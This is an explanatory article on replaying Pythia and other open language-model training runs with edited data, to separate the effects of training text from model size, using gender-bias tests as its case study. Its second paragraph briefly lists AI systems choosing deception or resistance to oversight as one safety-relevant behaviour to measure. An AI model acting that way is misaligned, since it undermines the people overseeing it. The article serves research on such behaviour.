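# Retraining open language models on altered data to separate the effects of data and model size

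## Open training runs whose data order is known

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probabilities to the pieces that actually follow. What the finished model does, such as whether it repeats stereotypes or explains how to culture a pathogen, depends on that text and on the model's size. These two influences are hard to tell apart by examining only the finished model. A few developers have published their training text in the order they used it, along with copies of the model saved during training. Anyone with enough computing power can take one of those copies, change the text that came next, resume training and compare the result with the original model.

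Four kinds of behavior count as safety-relevant here. A model shows social bias when it links groups of people to stereotypes, for example by preferring "her" to "him" for a librarian. Toxicity is insulting, threatening or hateful output. Hazardous knowledge is information that would help someone do serious harm. A model gives a misaligned answer when, asked what an AI system should do, it picks deception, resistance to oversight or another course its developers did not want. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the best-known set of open models with a known data order, used altered text to study only social bias.

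### What happens in a training run

The model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters or weights, and a model's size is its number of parameters. In each training step, the training program takes a fixed quantity of text, called a batch, and measures how poorly the model predicted the tokens in it. The program then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to reduce the error. A number called the learning rate scales the move. Developers usually lower the learning rate over the run, so a given batch tends to shift the weights less near the end than it would have earlier.

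Most training programs do not apply the gradient as it stands. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind Pythia, used a method called Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter θ: one of its gradients g and one of their squares. With Pythia's settings, and leaving out a correction that matters mainly at the start, the core of each step is

```
m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g
v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 g²
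θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + 10⁻⁸)
```

where η is the learning rate. The averages m and v make up the optimizer state. Their memory is short: m reflects roughly the last ten batches and v roughly the last twenty. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Someone who resumes from a checkpoint without the matching optimizer state starts both averages afresh, and the first few dozen updates then differ from those of the original run.

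A number called the seed determines the random initial weights and the shuffling of the training text. The original Pythia models all have seed 1234, according to a copy of EleutherAI's project description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A published seed does not always determine the data order, which is the sequence in which batches reach the model. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that conventional data-loading software produces a different sequence when the number of processors changes, and that different kinds of chip generate different random numbers from the same seed. The safest record of data order is therefore the batches themselves, or a tool that rebuilds them.

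### Why ready-made models do not separate size from data

Researchers can study the effect of model size without training anything by downloading a small model and a large one and giving both the same test. This works only if the models differ in little besides size.

Before training Pythia, Biderman and colleagues reviewed the model families that researchers were using for such comparisons. GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's earlier line, ranges from 125 million to 20 billion parameters. Its models differ in architecture, training code, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and the setup and order of their training data, though researchers commonly treated them as one consistent series. If the largest model does worse than the smallest on a toxicity test, any of those differences could be the reason. Carlini and others had already run into this problem in a 2022 study of how memorization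 grows with model size. They relied mainly on GPT-Neo and repeatedly remarked on the lack of a suitable suite.

Outsiders cannot edit the training text of OPT, Meta's family of models with up to 175 billion parameters, because Meta did not publish it. At the time of the review, OPT also had fewer than ten public checkpoints, and only for three middle sizes. BLOOM, a multilingual family from the BigScience collaboration, is better suited to such experiments. Its developers trained mostly in a known and consistent order, but when a run became unstable, they rewound it and skipped the problematic sequences without documenting the changes. Two BLOOM models of different sizes therefore differ slightly in what they processed and when. These differences are harmless for many purposes, but they matter when measuring a small effect on a bias test because, as Biderman and colleagues note, earlier work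 had suggested that data order alone can change a model's bias.

### What a replay requires

A replay resumes training from a checkpoint on the batches that originally followed it, either unchanged or edited. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, give the requirements in general form. Let M₁, M₂ and so on be the checkpoints of a run, and let D₂ be the text that the model processed between M₁ and M₂. To rerun that stretch with altered text, researchers need:

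- the text of D₂, divided and ordered as it was in the original run;
- the weights at M₁;
- the optimizer state at M₁;
- the training code and all hyperparameters, meaning the settings that developers choose themselves, such as the batch size and the learning-rate schedule.

Training on the unedited D₂ should reproduce M₂, so comparing M₂ with a model trained on an edited D₂ shows the effect of the edit.

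The optimizer state is probably the easiest of these items to do without. A researcher who lacks it can start both the edited and the unedited run with the optimizer's running averages set to zero, which keeps the comparison fair although neither run continues the original exactly. An unknown data order is a bigger problem because, even if both runs use a fresh shuffle of the corpus, nobody can tell which documents the checkpoint has already been trained on. Teams with larger budgets avoid the issue by training every model from scratch, as the DataDecide project did with many corpora at many model sizes.

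Replaying the unedited text may not lead back exactly to M₂, because computers round the result of nearly every operation on decimal numbers. As a result, (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c). Processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different hardware groups the additions differently. Donaghy and colleagues argue that for this reason even someone who follows a published recipe exactly will end up with slightly different weights. The difference can become large. The undated blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes restarting the 70-million-parameter Pythia model from its published initial weights, on the right data and with the original software versions. The cosine similarity between the new weights and the published ones (1 means they point in the same direction) was 0.9999 after 128 steps and 0.93 after 1,000. Replaying the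 unedited text on the same machines as the edited text is therefore safer than relying on the published endpoint.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, retrained the 160-million-parameter model from scratch with a new seed to get checkpoints every 50 steps in an early phase. Their model's prediction error on unseen text differed from that of EleutherAI's model by 0.287 at step 1,000 and by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onward. The two models closely resemble each other, but EleutherAI's could not serve as the unedited control for an experiment that edits the new model's training data, because the seed and data order would also differ.

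### The Pythia suite

EleutherAI built Pythia for this kind of research. The suite has eight sizes, named by rounded parameter count: 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. Each model trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for a total of 299,892,736,000 tokens. EleutherAI's model card *Pythia-70M* lists 154 checkpoints for each model: one at step 0, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps. EleutherAI also supplies the shuffled, tokenized text and a tool that displays the batches for any range of steps.

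The training text is the Pile, an English collection from 22 sources that include academic papers, web pages, books and computer code. EleutherAI trained each model size twice, once on the standard Pile and once on a copy from which it had removed near-duplicate documents. The standard Pile holds 334 billion tokens, slightly more than the models trained on it processed. The deduplicated copy holds 207 billion, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times, starting the second pass around step 99,000. If researchers alter documents in a replay near the end of a deduplicated run, the model has therefore already processed those documents once in their original wording.

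Within each copy, all eight sizes received the same batches in the same order, a property that GPT-Neo and the others lack. But the models differ in more than size. The learning rate starts at 0.001 for the 70M model and at 0.00012 for the two largest, which follows common practice but means that the same batch changes the models by different amounts. EleutherAI trained the 1B model in a different numerical format after an unrecoverable instability. Pythia Paths, an anonymous note and so a weak source, reports that the 6.9B and 12B models also started from a different type of random initialization. Biderman and colleagues recommend counting parameters without the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. By that count, the 70M model has only 19 million parameters, and the largest model is about 600 times the size of the smallest instead of 170 times.

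Pythia's optimizer states are only partly public. As of March 2025, EleutherAI's project description offered the final step's states for download and directed researchers to write to two staff members for the rest. A replay has to start from an earlier step, so the final states are no use for one. Biderman and colleagues had the earlier states when they swapped masculine pronouns for feminine ones late in training. According to Pythia Paths, many intermediate states have since appeared online, but their names and coverage are inconsistent, and exact continuation from them is still unproven. Anyone planning a replay should first check the states for the model size and step they need.

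The released files also contain errors, and one affects attempts to separate data from size. EleutherAI's 2.8B model labeled as deduplicated appears to have been trained on the standard Pile. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence of this, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, from a test that correlates a model's probabilities for training passages with the positions of those passages in a given run. The test works because models give slightly higher probability to text from later in their training. The blog post on reproducing Pythia describes retraining the 2.8B model from step 0 on both versions of the text. In every setup, the standard Pile gave weights slightly closer to the published ones. For the 70M model, used as a control, the deduplicated Pile gave the closer weights, as the label implies.

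A researcher who compares the deduplicated models across sizes may therefore find that the 2.8B model breaks the pattern and mistake an effect of data for an effect of size. The blog's author also found that some files of the standard 2.8B model were copies of its deduplicated counterpart. Anyone who used those files to compare the two models would have seen no effect of data, because they were comparing a model with itself. EleutherAI was correcting the files when the post appeared.

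### Other open releases

Since 2023, several groups have published model weights together with data and code. Donaghy and colleagues name OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Apertus (a group of Swiss institutions) and Marin (a community project) as examples, alongside Pythia. Publishing these materials does not guarantee that a training run can be replayed, because a list of data sources and proportions does not show which document came at which step. In the table, "not established" means that an item is neither confirmed nor ruled out.

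| Release | Sizes with public checkpoints | Data order | Optimizer states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | eight, 70M to 12B | public | final step public, earlier steps in part |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B | obtained for the first training stage | needed for existing replays; public extent not established |
| Olmo 3 | 7B at least | not established | not established |
| Marin | not established | not established | not established |
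| Apertus | not established | not established | not established |
| LLM360 (Amber, Crystal) | 7B each | not established | not established |
| Instella-MoE | 16B | not established | not established |
| Open-1B | 1.6B | public, by its developer's account | saved with checkpoints, by its developer's account |

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Olmo 3 checkpoints from all three training stages, beginning with step 0. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the two LLM360 models, Amber and Crystal. Amber and Crystal are the same size, but Amber's training text is mainly natural language and Crystal's is heavy in code. Comparing them changes a great deal of data at once, so checkpoints alone are not enough to isolate the effect of a specific change in data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model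 trained on AMD processors and released with its data mixtures, code and weights from every major stage.

Open-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026, is designed to be the most exactly reproducible of these runs. Its developers fixed the order of every addition in the computation, so any single training step should give bit-for-bit identical results on different kinds of hardware. They save a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the seed determines the data order regardless of the number of processors. On the full cluster, ordinary software ran about five times faster than this method. These claims all come from the developers. Since Open-1B comes in only one size, retraining it can show how an edit to the data affects that model but not whether a larger model would react differently.

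OLMo 2 comes in several sizes, and Nadkarni and colleagues have used it for replays. Kuditipudi and colleagues worked with the ordered text of its first stage, but they thank two colleagues for help in reconstructing the OLMo data, which suggests that the order could not simply be downloaded. The first stage of the 1B model ends at step 1,907,359, while the published steps of the 7B model stop at 928,646. Either the batches or the total amount of text must differ between the two, so the same step number does not mark the same point in the data. Among the releases in the table, only Pythia is known to let researchers make the same edit to the same stretch of text at several sizes with the order held fixed.

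## What a retraining experiment measures, and what it costs

Suppose researchers train a small model with N₁ parameters and a large one with N₂, each once on the original text D and once on an altered version D′. They can then compare four results, Y(N₁, D), Y(N₁, D′), Y(N₂, D) and Y(N₂, D′). Here Y is any score of a model's behavior, such as the share of test sentences in which it prefers the stereotyped wording.

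```
data effect at size N:    Y(N, D′) − Y(N, D)
size effect on data D:    Y(N₂, D) − Y(N₁, D)
interaction:              [Y(N₂, D′) − Y(N₂, D)] − [Y(N₁, D′) − Y(N₁, D)]
```

In a replay, D and D′ are the same text up to the starting checkpoint and then differ only where the researchers made edits. Chance affects every run, so Y should strictly be an average over many runs with different seeds.

Reordering the four terms shows that the interaction also equals the size effect on D′ minus the size effect on D. If the interaction is not zero, the edit has a different effect at each size, and the effect of size depends on the text. If it is zero, researchers can test an edit on a small, cheap model and expect the same change in the large one. A data effect takes two training runs to measure, and an interaction takes four.

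### The same quantities in causal terms

Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, explain the standard definition of a causal effect with an online forum whose users mark their posts with a female or a male icon. For each post, Y(1) is the number of likes it would receive with the female icon, and Y(0) is the number it would receive with the male one. The average effect is the expected value of the difference. Researchers can also compute it within a subgroup G, such as posts about politics:

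```
average effect:          E[Y(1) − Y(0)]
effect in subgroup G:    E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G]
```

In a retraining experiment, the training run corresponds to the post, the data edit corresponds to the icon, and model size defines the subgroup. The data effect at one size is therefore a subgroup effect, and the interaction between data and size is the difference between two subgroup effects.

A post has only one icon at a time, so nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same post. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A replay nearly avoids this problem because researchers can copy a checkpoint and continue training one copy on the edited text and the other on the original. The result applies only to that checkpoint. For example, a Pythia replay gives the data effect for a single seed, which may differ from the average over seeds.

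Anyone who only observes the forum must also deal with confounders, variables that influence both the icon and the number of likes. Feder and colleagues give the example of experienced users, who may be more likely to change the default icon and also write more popular posts. Comparisons between ready-made models, such as those in the GPT-Neo family, have the same weakness.

A replay is an intervention on the training text. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that separates intervening from observing. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* explains that conditioning on T = t means looking at the cases where T happens to equal t, while do(T = t) means setting T to t whatever it would otherwise have been. Pearl compared intervening to surgery because, as *Causality, mediation and time* describes it, an intervention cuts the influences on one variable and leaves the rest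 of the system alone.

Nadkarni and colleagues point out that changing a few tokens tests a precise hypothesis but may be too weak to have a measurable effect. Removing many documents is more likely to change behavior, but it also shifts word frequencies and the mix of subjects, and either shift could be what caused the change. They add that a data effect shows that the edited property is a cause of the behavior, but not that it is the only one. For example, an edit has a causal effect even if it lowers a bias score by only a tenth.

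### A worked example

The scores in this table are invented. They run from 0 to 1, and 0.50 means no preference for the stereotype.

| | Original text | Edited text | Data effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.60 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Large model | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Size effect | +0.10 | −0.02 | interaction: −0.12 |

The large model is more biased than the small one when both are trained on the original text, but slightly less biased when both are trained on the edited text. Someone who tested only the original models would therefore wrongly conclude that bias grows with size regardless of the data. The edit removes most of the large model's bias but has little effect on the small model, so a team that could afford to retrain only the small model would conclude that the edit hardly matters. The average of the two data effects, −0.09, describes neither model well.

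The example also shows why it can be impossible to say what share of a difference comes from the data. The large model trained on the edited text scores 0.05 lower than the small model trained on the original text. If we change the size first, the score rises by 0.10 and the edit then lowers it by 0.15. If we edit the text first, the score falls by 0.03 and the larger size lowers it by another 0.02. Both accounts are correct, because data and size have fixed shares only when the interaction is zero.

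### How the unit can change the verdict

An interaction compares the sizes of two changes, so it can depend on the unit. Suppose that an edit raises a score from 0.50 to 0.60 in a small model and from 0.90 to 0.95 in a large one. In percentage points, the small model changed twice as much. Many statisticians would use log-odds instead, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score p:

| Model | Change in score | In points | In log-odds |
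|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 to 0.60 | +10 | 0.00 to 0.41, or +0.41 |
| Large | 0.90 to 0.95 | +5 | 2.20 to 2.94, or +0.75 |

In log-odds, the large model changed more, and the interaction has the opposite sign. Both units are valid, but log-odds give more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. Moving from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the number of remaining exceptions, while moving from 0.50 to 0.60 removes only a fifth of them.

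This problem is likely whenever large and small models start from different scores. On one of their two bias tests, Biderman and colleagues found that swapping pronouns had its most prominent effect in the larger models, but they noted that those models were more biased to begin with.

According to a general rule from measurement theory, described in *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, no change of unit that keeps the scores in order can remove an interaction if the lines in a plot of the results cross. The lines cross for the invented bias scores because the large model scores higher than the small one on the original text and lower on the edited text. For any increasing function f, f(0.70) − f(0.60) is positive and f(0.55) − f(0.57) is negative, so the interaction stays negative. Geneticists rely on the same reasoning, according to *Choice of phenotype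 scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, when a gene variant raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. In a real experiment, chance could easily produce the 0.02 gap that the reversal in the example depends on.

When the lines don't cross, the researcher has to choose a unit and justify it. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default for outcomes with a lower and an upper limit, and advises reporting the result in two or more units when the right one is uncertain. That advice also suits bias scores and requires no extra training.

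### What changes along with size

Researchers can measure the effect of data by comparing two training runs that differ only in their text, but models of different sizes cannot share all their other settings. The table compares Pythia with DataDecide, the Allen Institute for AI's collection of models trained on 25 data recipes. Each recipe specifies the text sources, filtering, deduplication and mixing.

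| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Peak learning rate | Sequences per batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 300 billion | 4,300 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 143,000 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 300 billion | 210 | 0.0002 | 1,024 | 143,000 |
| Pythia 12B | 300 billion | 25 | 0.00012 | 1,024 | 143,000 |
| DataDecide 4M | 0.4 billion | 100 | 0.014 | 32 | 5,725 |
| DataDecide 150M | 15 billion | 100 | 0.0042 | 192 | 38,157 |
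| DataDecide 1B | 100 billion | 100 | 0.0021 | 704 | 69,369 |

All Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so tokens per parameter fall from about 4,300 in the smallest model to 25 in the largest, or from about 15,900 to 26 by the narrower parameter count that Biderman and colleagues recommend. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) instead fixed the ratio at about 100, so its 1B model trained on 250 times as much text as its 4M model. When the number of parameters varies, developers can fix the amount of text or the ratio, but not both.

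The ratio of training tokens to parameters matters because it affects how thoroughly a model is trained for its size. Magnusson and colleagues describe 100 tokens per parameter as five times the "Chinchilla" ratio, which puts that ratio at about 20. Hoffmann and others estimated in 2022 that it makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. By this standard, Pythia 12B was trained on slightly more text than the optimum, and Pythia 70M on more than 200 times the optimum. If an edit to the data changes the 12B model more, the reason may be its greater capacity, but it may also be that the model is less thoroughly trained for its size.

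Learning rates also differ by size in both suites. A rate that suits a small model may suit a large one badly, so using the same rate for all sizes would not make the comparison fair. Magnusson and colleagues used established formulas to set each model's learning rate and batch size, so that the effects of poorly chosen settings would not be mistaken for effects of the data. The shape of the network also varies, and larger models do not always have more layers. Pythia 1B has 16, while Pythia 410M has 24.

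Biderman and colleagues at EleutherAI removed some differences of this kind, at considerable expense, by retraining the whole Pythia suite. In the preliminary release, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models were trained with batches twice as large as the other models'. The learning rate fell to zero for the 6.9B and 12B models, but only to 10% of its peak for the smaller ones. The retrained models all used the same batch size and the same form of learning-rate schedule.

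Earlier checkpoints can match tokens per parameter within Pythia, but their learning rates differ from those of finished models. At about step 17,000, the 1.4B model has processed 25 tokens per parameter, the same as the finished 12B model. Its learning rate is still at 97% of its peak, whereas the 12B model's has fallen to 10%. Magnusson and colleagues faced a related problem when they fitted curves to predict a model's error from its training compute. They used only fully trained models for these fits, because including earlier checkpoints would have required modeling the learning-rate schedule too.

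Feder and colleagues give a general condition for such cases, called consistency, which requires that a treatment have no hidden versions with different effects. In their example, a female icon is sometimes red and sometimes blue, and the color affects likes but nobody recorded it. Even a randomized experiment would not fix this. "Having 6.9 billion parameters" is a treatment with many versions, since models of that size can differ in depth, learning rate and amount of training text.

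An interaction between data and model size is easier to establish than a plain size effect because it compares two data effects, each measured with other settings held constant. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the edit had different effects in those two training setups. Attributing the difference to the number of parameters requires more evidence, such as the same pattern in one suite that fixes the amount of text and another that fixes tokens per parameter.

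### Dose and timing

The data effect also depends on how much text the researchers change and when the model processes it. Nadkarni and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Kandpal and others removed 30% of the training text before training a model from scratch. Biderman and colleagues swapped pronouns in the last 7% of training tokens (21 billion), and for one model in the last 21% (63 billion).

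Those percentages overstate the role of the edited text, because the learning rate is low by then. Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve from its peak to a tenth of the peak. Let x be the fraction of training completed. Leaving out a short warm-up at the start, the learning rate η and the share of the summed learning rate that falls in the last fraction f of training are

```
η(x) = η_peak · [0.55 + 0.45 cos(πx)]

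share(f) = ∫[1−f to 1] η(x) dx  /  ∫[0 to 1] η(x) dx
         = [0.55 f − (0.45/π) sin(πf)] / 0.55
         = f − 0.260 sin(πf)

share(0.07) = 0.070 − 0.057 = 0.013
share(0.21) = 0.210 − 0.160 = 0.050
```

The last 7% of the tokens therefore account for about 1.3% of the summed learning rate, and the last 21% account for about 5%. The middle 7% would account for 7%, over five times as much as the last 7%.

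The shares are the same for every Pythia size only because the learning-rate schedules now have the same shape. In the preliminary release, the two largest models' learning rates fell to zero, and the same calculation gives a share of 0.06% for their last 7% of training. A replay of that version would have given these models less than a twentieth of the small models' dose, relative to the rest of their training. It would have been easy to mistake the resulting difference in data effects for an effect of model size.

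This calculation is only a rough guide. Adding up learning rates makes sense because, under Adam, the size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate and much less on gradient size. But the sum doesn't account for direction. Updates in different directions partly cancel, while a consistent change to the data, such as feminine pronouns in every batch, can keep pushing the weights the same way, so 1.3% may understate its effect.

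Text near the end of training also has little or nothing after it to undo its effect. This is consistent with Kuditipudi and colleagues' finding that models give slightly higher probability to text from later in training. The model processes an early edit at a high learning rate, but the long stretch of unedited text that follows may gradually erase its effect.

Even where the shares are equal, the same edit gives models of different sizes different absolute doses. Over the last 7% of training, the learning rates sum to about 1.0 for the 70M model and about 0.12 for the 6.9B model. These sums roughly indicate how far a single weight could move if every update pushed it in the same direction. They don't show which model's behavior would change more, because the larger model has many more weights that can move together.

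### What the experiments cost

Repeating a fraction of training takes the same fraction of the original computing time, provided that the hardware and software run equally fast. Biderman and colleagues report the computing time for full runs in hours on Nvidia A100 processors. The other two columns are calculated from those hours by multiplication.

| Pythia model | Full run, A100-hours | Last 7% | Last 21% |
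|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 510 | 36 | 107 |
| 410M | 2,540 | 178 | 533 |
| 1.4B | 7,120 | 498 | 1,495 |
| 6.9B | 33,500 | 2,345 | 7,035 |
| 12B | 72,300 | 5,061 | 15,183 |

EleutherAI trained the 6.9B model on 128 processors, and replaying the last 7% of training on the same number would take about 18 hours. Replaying the unedited text as a control doubles the compute. A full two-by-two experiment on the 410M and 6.9B models, with controls, would take about 5,000 A100-hours. The 410M model would account for only 7% of that total, so adding more small models takes little extra compute, and the total depends mostly on the size of the largest model.

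Retraining takes this little compute only when researchers edit text near the end of training or measure the effect soon after the edit. If they edit text in the first tenth of a run and want to know how the finished model behaves, they must repeat the rest of the run, which takes more than 30,000 A100-hours for the 6.9B model. Nadkarni and colleagues avoided this by stopping after 500 steps for a 1B model and 150 steps for a 7B model, so their results describe models early in training.

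Training every model from scratch takes far more computation. DataDecide consists of 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 sizes and three seeds. Magnusson and colleagues put the total at about 820,000 hours on the H100, a newer and faster Nvidia processor. That is about 350 times the processor hours used for the 6.9B replay, but hours on different chips with different training software are not directly comparable.

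A better comparison is the amount of arithmetic, commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token. By this measure, the 6.9B replay takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, slightly more than a single 1B run in DataDecide, which takes about 7 × 10²⁰. DataDecide's 75 runs of that size alone required about 65 times as much arithmetic as the replay.

The larger budget lets researchers compare any two of the 25 recipes, which gives 300 pairs at each of 14 sizes. But two recipes can differ in sources, filtering and deduplication at once, so the data effect between them often can't be traced to a single cause. A replay tests only one edit at one size, but it makes the cause of the change much clearer.

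DataDecide also includes repeated runs with new seeds, which Pythia's developers decided they could not afford. Biderman and colleagues estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computing. If that figure covers one model of each size per seed, the price is about $3 per A100-hour, and the 6.9B replay would cost about $7,000. Researchers can repeat such a replay several times from the same checkpoint, but to test whether the data effect holds for another seed, they first need a baseline run with that seed, which would cost about $100,000 for the 6.9B model.

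## Swapping pronouns late in Pythia's training

Biderman and colleagues included a replay of their own as a demonstration when they introduced Pythia. They asked whether the models would show less gender bias if part of their training text had contained different pronouns. Other researchers had already reduced gender bias by fine-tuning on text that balances the genders, which means training a finished model a little further on that text. Their work did not show which features of the original training text produce the bias.

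### How the replay worked

The experiment used the deduplicated models with 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters. For each one, the researchers loaded the checkpoint and optimizer state from step 133,000, which is 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens, before the end of training. They then resumed training on the same batches in the same order, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. They also ran a longer version for the 1.4B model only, starting 63 billion tokens before the end, at about step 113,000.

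In their introduction, Biderman and colleagues write that they modified a majority of the pronouns. According to EleutherAI's model card for the altered 1.4B model, they replaced all the masculine ones. Both descriptions can be true if most pronouns in the corpus are masculine.

By this description, the edit did not change names or nouns. A sentence such as "The king took off his crown" would become "The king took off her crown". The edit broke the usual agreement between pronouns and words like "king", "father" or "John", changed the pronouns that accompany occupations, and greatly increased the total number of feminine pronouns. Any of these changes could influence a bias score.

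### The two bias tests

Neither test was designed for models that predict text from left to right, so Biderman and colleagues adapted both.

WinoBias consists of sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. The original benchmark measures whether a program links the pronoun to the right occupation more often when the answer fits a stereotype, so each item has a pro-stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical version. Biderman and colleagues kept only the pro-stereotypical versions and turned them into multiple-choice questions. In their example, the model receives the sentence "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were." It must then choose whether "him" or "her" can replace "the librarian". The pronoun it gives the higher probability counts as its answer, and "her" counts as the stereotyped answer. The sentence does not reveal the librarian's gender,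 so the question tests which gender the model associates with the occupation.

The score is the share of stereotyped answers. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and one that answers at random scores 0.5.

CrowS-Pairs presents two versions of a sentence, one more stereotyped than the other. A made-up pair might be "He repaired the engine himself" and "She repaired the engine herself". For each version, the researchers calculate the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the sentence. For a sentence of T tokens,

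```
perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens) )
```

The score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped version has the lower perplexity, so 50% means no overall preference. Biderman and colleagues scored only the pairs about gender. They used a revised English edition from 2022 because earlier work had questioned the validity of the original.

### What changed

Both scores fell at all four sizes. On WinoBias, the 6.9B model's score dropped below 0.5 during the replay, which means its preference changed from pro-stereotypical to anti-stereotypical. On CrowS-Pairs, scores fell most in the larger models. Biderman and colleagues plot these results but give no table of scores, so the size of each data effect is known only roughly. They do not discuss whether the longer replay of the 1.4B model reduced bias more than the shorter one.

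To check whether the edit had damaged the models in other ways, Biderman and colleagues used LAMBADA, a test in which a model must predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. Before the edit, the deduplicated models answered 19% (70M), 52% (410M), 62% (1.4B) and 69% (6.9B) of the items correctly, and the altered models showed no major drop in accuracy. In the main text, the researchers call the change a marginal decrease in perplexity, but lower perplexity would be an improvement, so they probably meant a slight loss of performance.

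LAMBADA is a limited check for this edit because it scores only the final word of each passage. If a model began writing "she" for every man in the middle of a story, its score would hardly change. Measuring prediction error on unaltered text that contains masculine pronouns would reveal that damage directly.

The direction of the main result is credible. Each altered model shares its first 133,000 steps with its baseline, or 113,000 in the longer version, and scores fell on two differently constructed tests in all five replays. Nadkarni and colleagues later obtained a reduction with a similar edit to OLMo 2. However, Biderman and colleagues do not report a replay of the unedited text, and rounding differences between machines could account for part of the gap between an altered model and the published one. A second useful control would replace equally common words that have nothing to do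 with gender and measure how far the scores move.

### Whether the effect grows with size

Biderman and colleagues conclude from the WinoBias results that the effect of the swap increases with model size. The evidence for this interaction between data and size is weaker than the evidence that bias fell.

Their explanations for the two tests are hard to reconcile. For WinoBias, they suggest that larger models show less pro-stereotypical bias because they can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns. For CrowS-Pairs, they observe that the larger models start out more biased, and suggest that greater capacity makes them learn biased patterns more strongly. The WinoBias explanation may refer to the models after the swap, in which case the two are compatible. If it refers to the original models, greater capacity is used to explain less bias on one test and more bias on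 the other, so the two results give it little support.

A model's starting score matters because a more biased model can lose more bias. Suppose the swap removes half of a model's preference. A CrowS-Pairs score of 54% would fall by two points to 52%, and a score of 62% by six points to 56%. The larger fall would look like greater sensitivity to the data, although the edit had the same proportional effect on both models.

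Later measurements of the original models do not show a steady rise in bias with size. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) includes scores for the original deduplicated models on sentence pairs from WinoBias and from Winogender, a similar test. Each score is the percentage of pairs on which a model shows no strong preference for either gender, so higher is better. The table also gives Pythia's accuracy on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which of two choices an ambiguous word refers to. Guessing gives about 50%.

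| Unaltered model | WinoBias, no strong preference | Winogender, no strong preference | WinoGrande accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 14.6% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 22.5% | 27.9% | 53.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 14.5% | 22.5% | 56.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 16.1% | 28.8% | 63.1% |

On WinoBias, the smallest model and the 1.4B model have preferences of nearly equal strength, and the 410M model has the weakest. On Winogender, the smallest model has the strongest preferences. These figures cannot replace the missing baseline scores, because a strong preference worsens a model's score even when it contradicts the stereotype. But given these figures, it is unsafe to assume that larger Pythia models always start out more biased.

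The last column suggests another possible cause of the apparent interaction. The 70M model does no better than guessing on WinoGrande, and it may not understand the multiple-choice question that Biderman and colleagues used for WinoBias. Their results on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which also tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, support this suspicion. The deduplicated 70M, 160M and 1B models all score exactly 36.5%. The most likely reason is that each model gives the same answer to every item.

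A model that cannot use the question in a WinoBias prompt will score near 0.5 whatever its training text contained. Even if the pronoun swap changed the model's associations considerably, the measured effect will be small because the test cannot detect them. This is less of a problem with CrowS-Pairs, which only requires the model to assign probabilities to ordinary sentences. The larger effects in larger models on CrowS-Pairs therefore help support an interaction between data and model size, although the models' different starting points also complicate that comparison.

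The reversal in the 6.9B model is the best evidence that model size matters. An edit that removed the same fraction of every model's bias could bring a score close to 0.5 but never below it. Biderman and colleagues mention a reversal only for the largest model. If the smaller models stayed above 0.5, the swap reversed the preference at 6.9B but only reduced it in the others.

That conclusion still rests on one altered run at one size. If the swap's effect were unrelated to size, it would still increase with size across four models one time in 24 by chance. Biderman and colleagues trained one baseline of each size and report no repeated replays, so their results can't show how much of the difference between sizes is run-to-run variation. The sizes also differ in learning rate and in training tokens per parameter. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues found that bias fell more in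 the smaller of two models, which also started out more biased. The idea that the effect depends on starting bias fits the two experiments at least as well as the idea that it grows with size.

### Why a score of 0.5 can hide a bias

The swap only replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones, which left hardly any masculine pronouns in the training text. A model that adapted fully to this text would use "her" for everyone, and it would get the same WinoBias score as an unbiased model.

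Suppose that half the items concern occupations stereotyped as female and half concern occupations stereotyped as male. Let a be the share of the first group for which the model answers "her", and b the share of the second group for which it does. The stereotyped answer is "her" in the first group and "him" in the second, so

```
score = [a + (1 − b)] / 2 = 0.5 + (a − b) / 2
```

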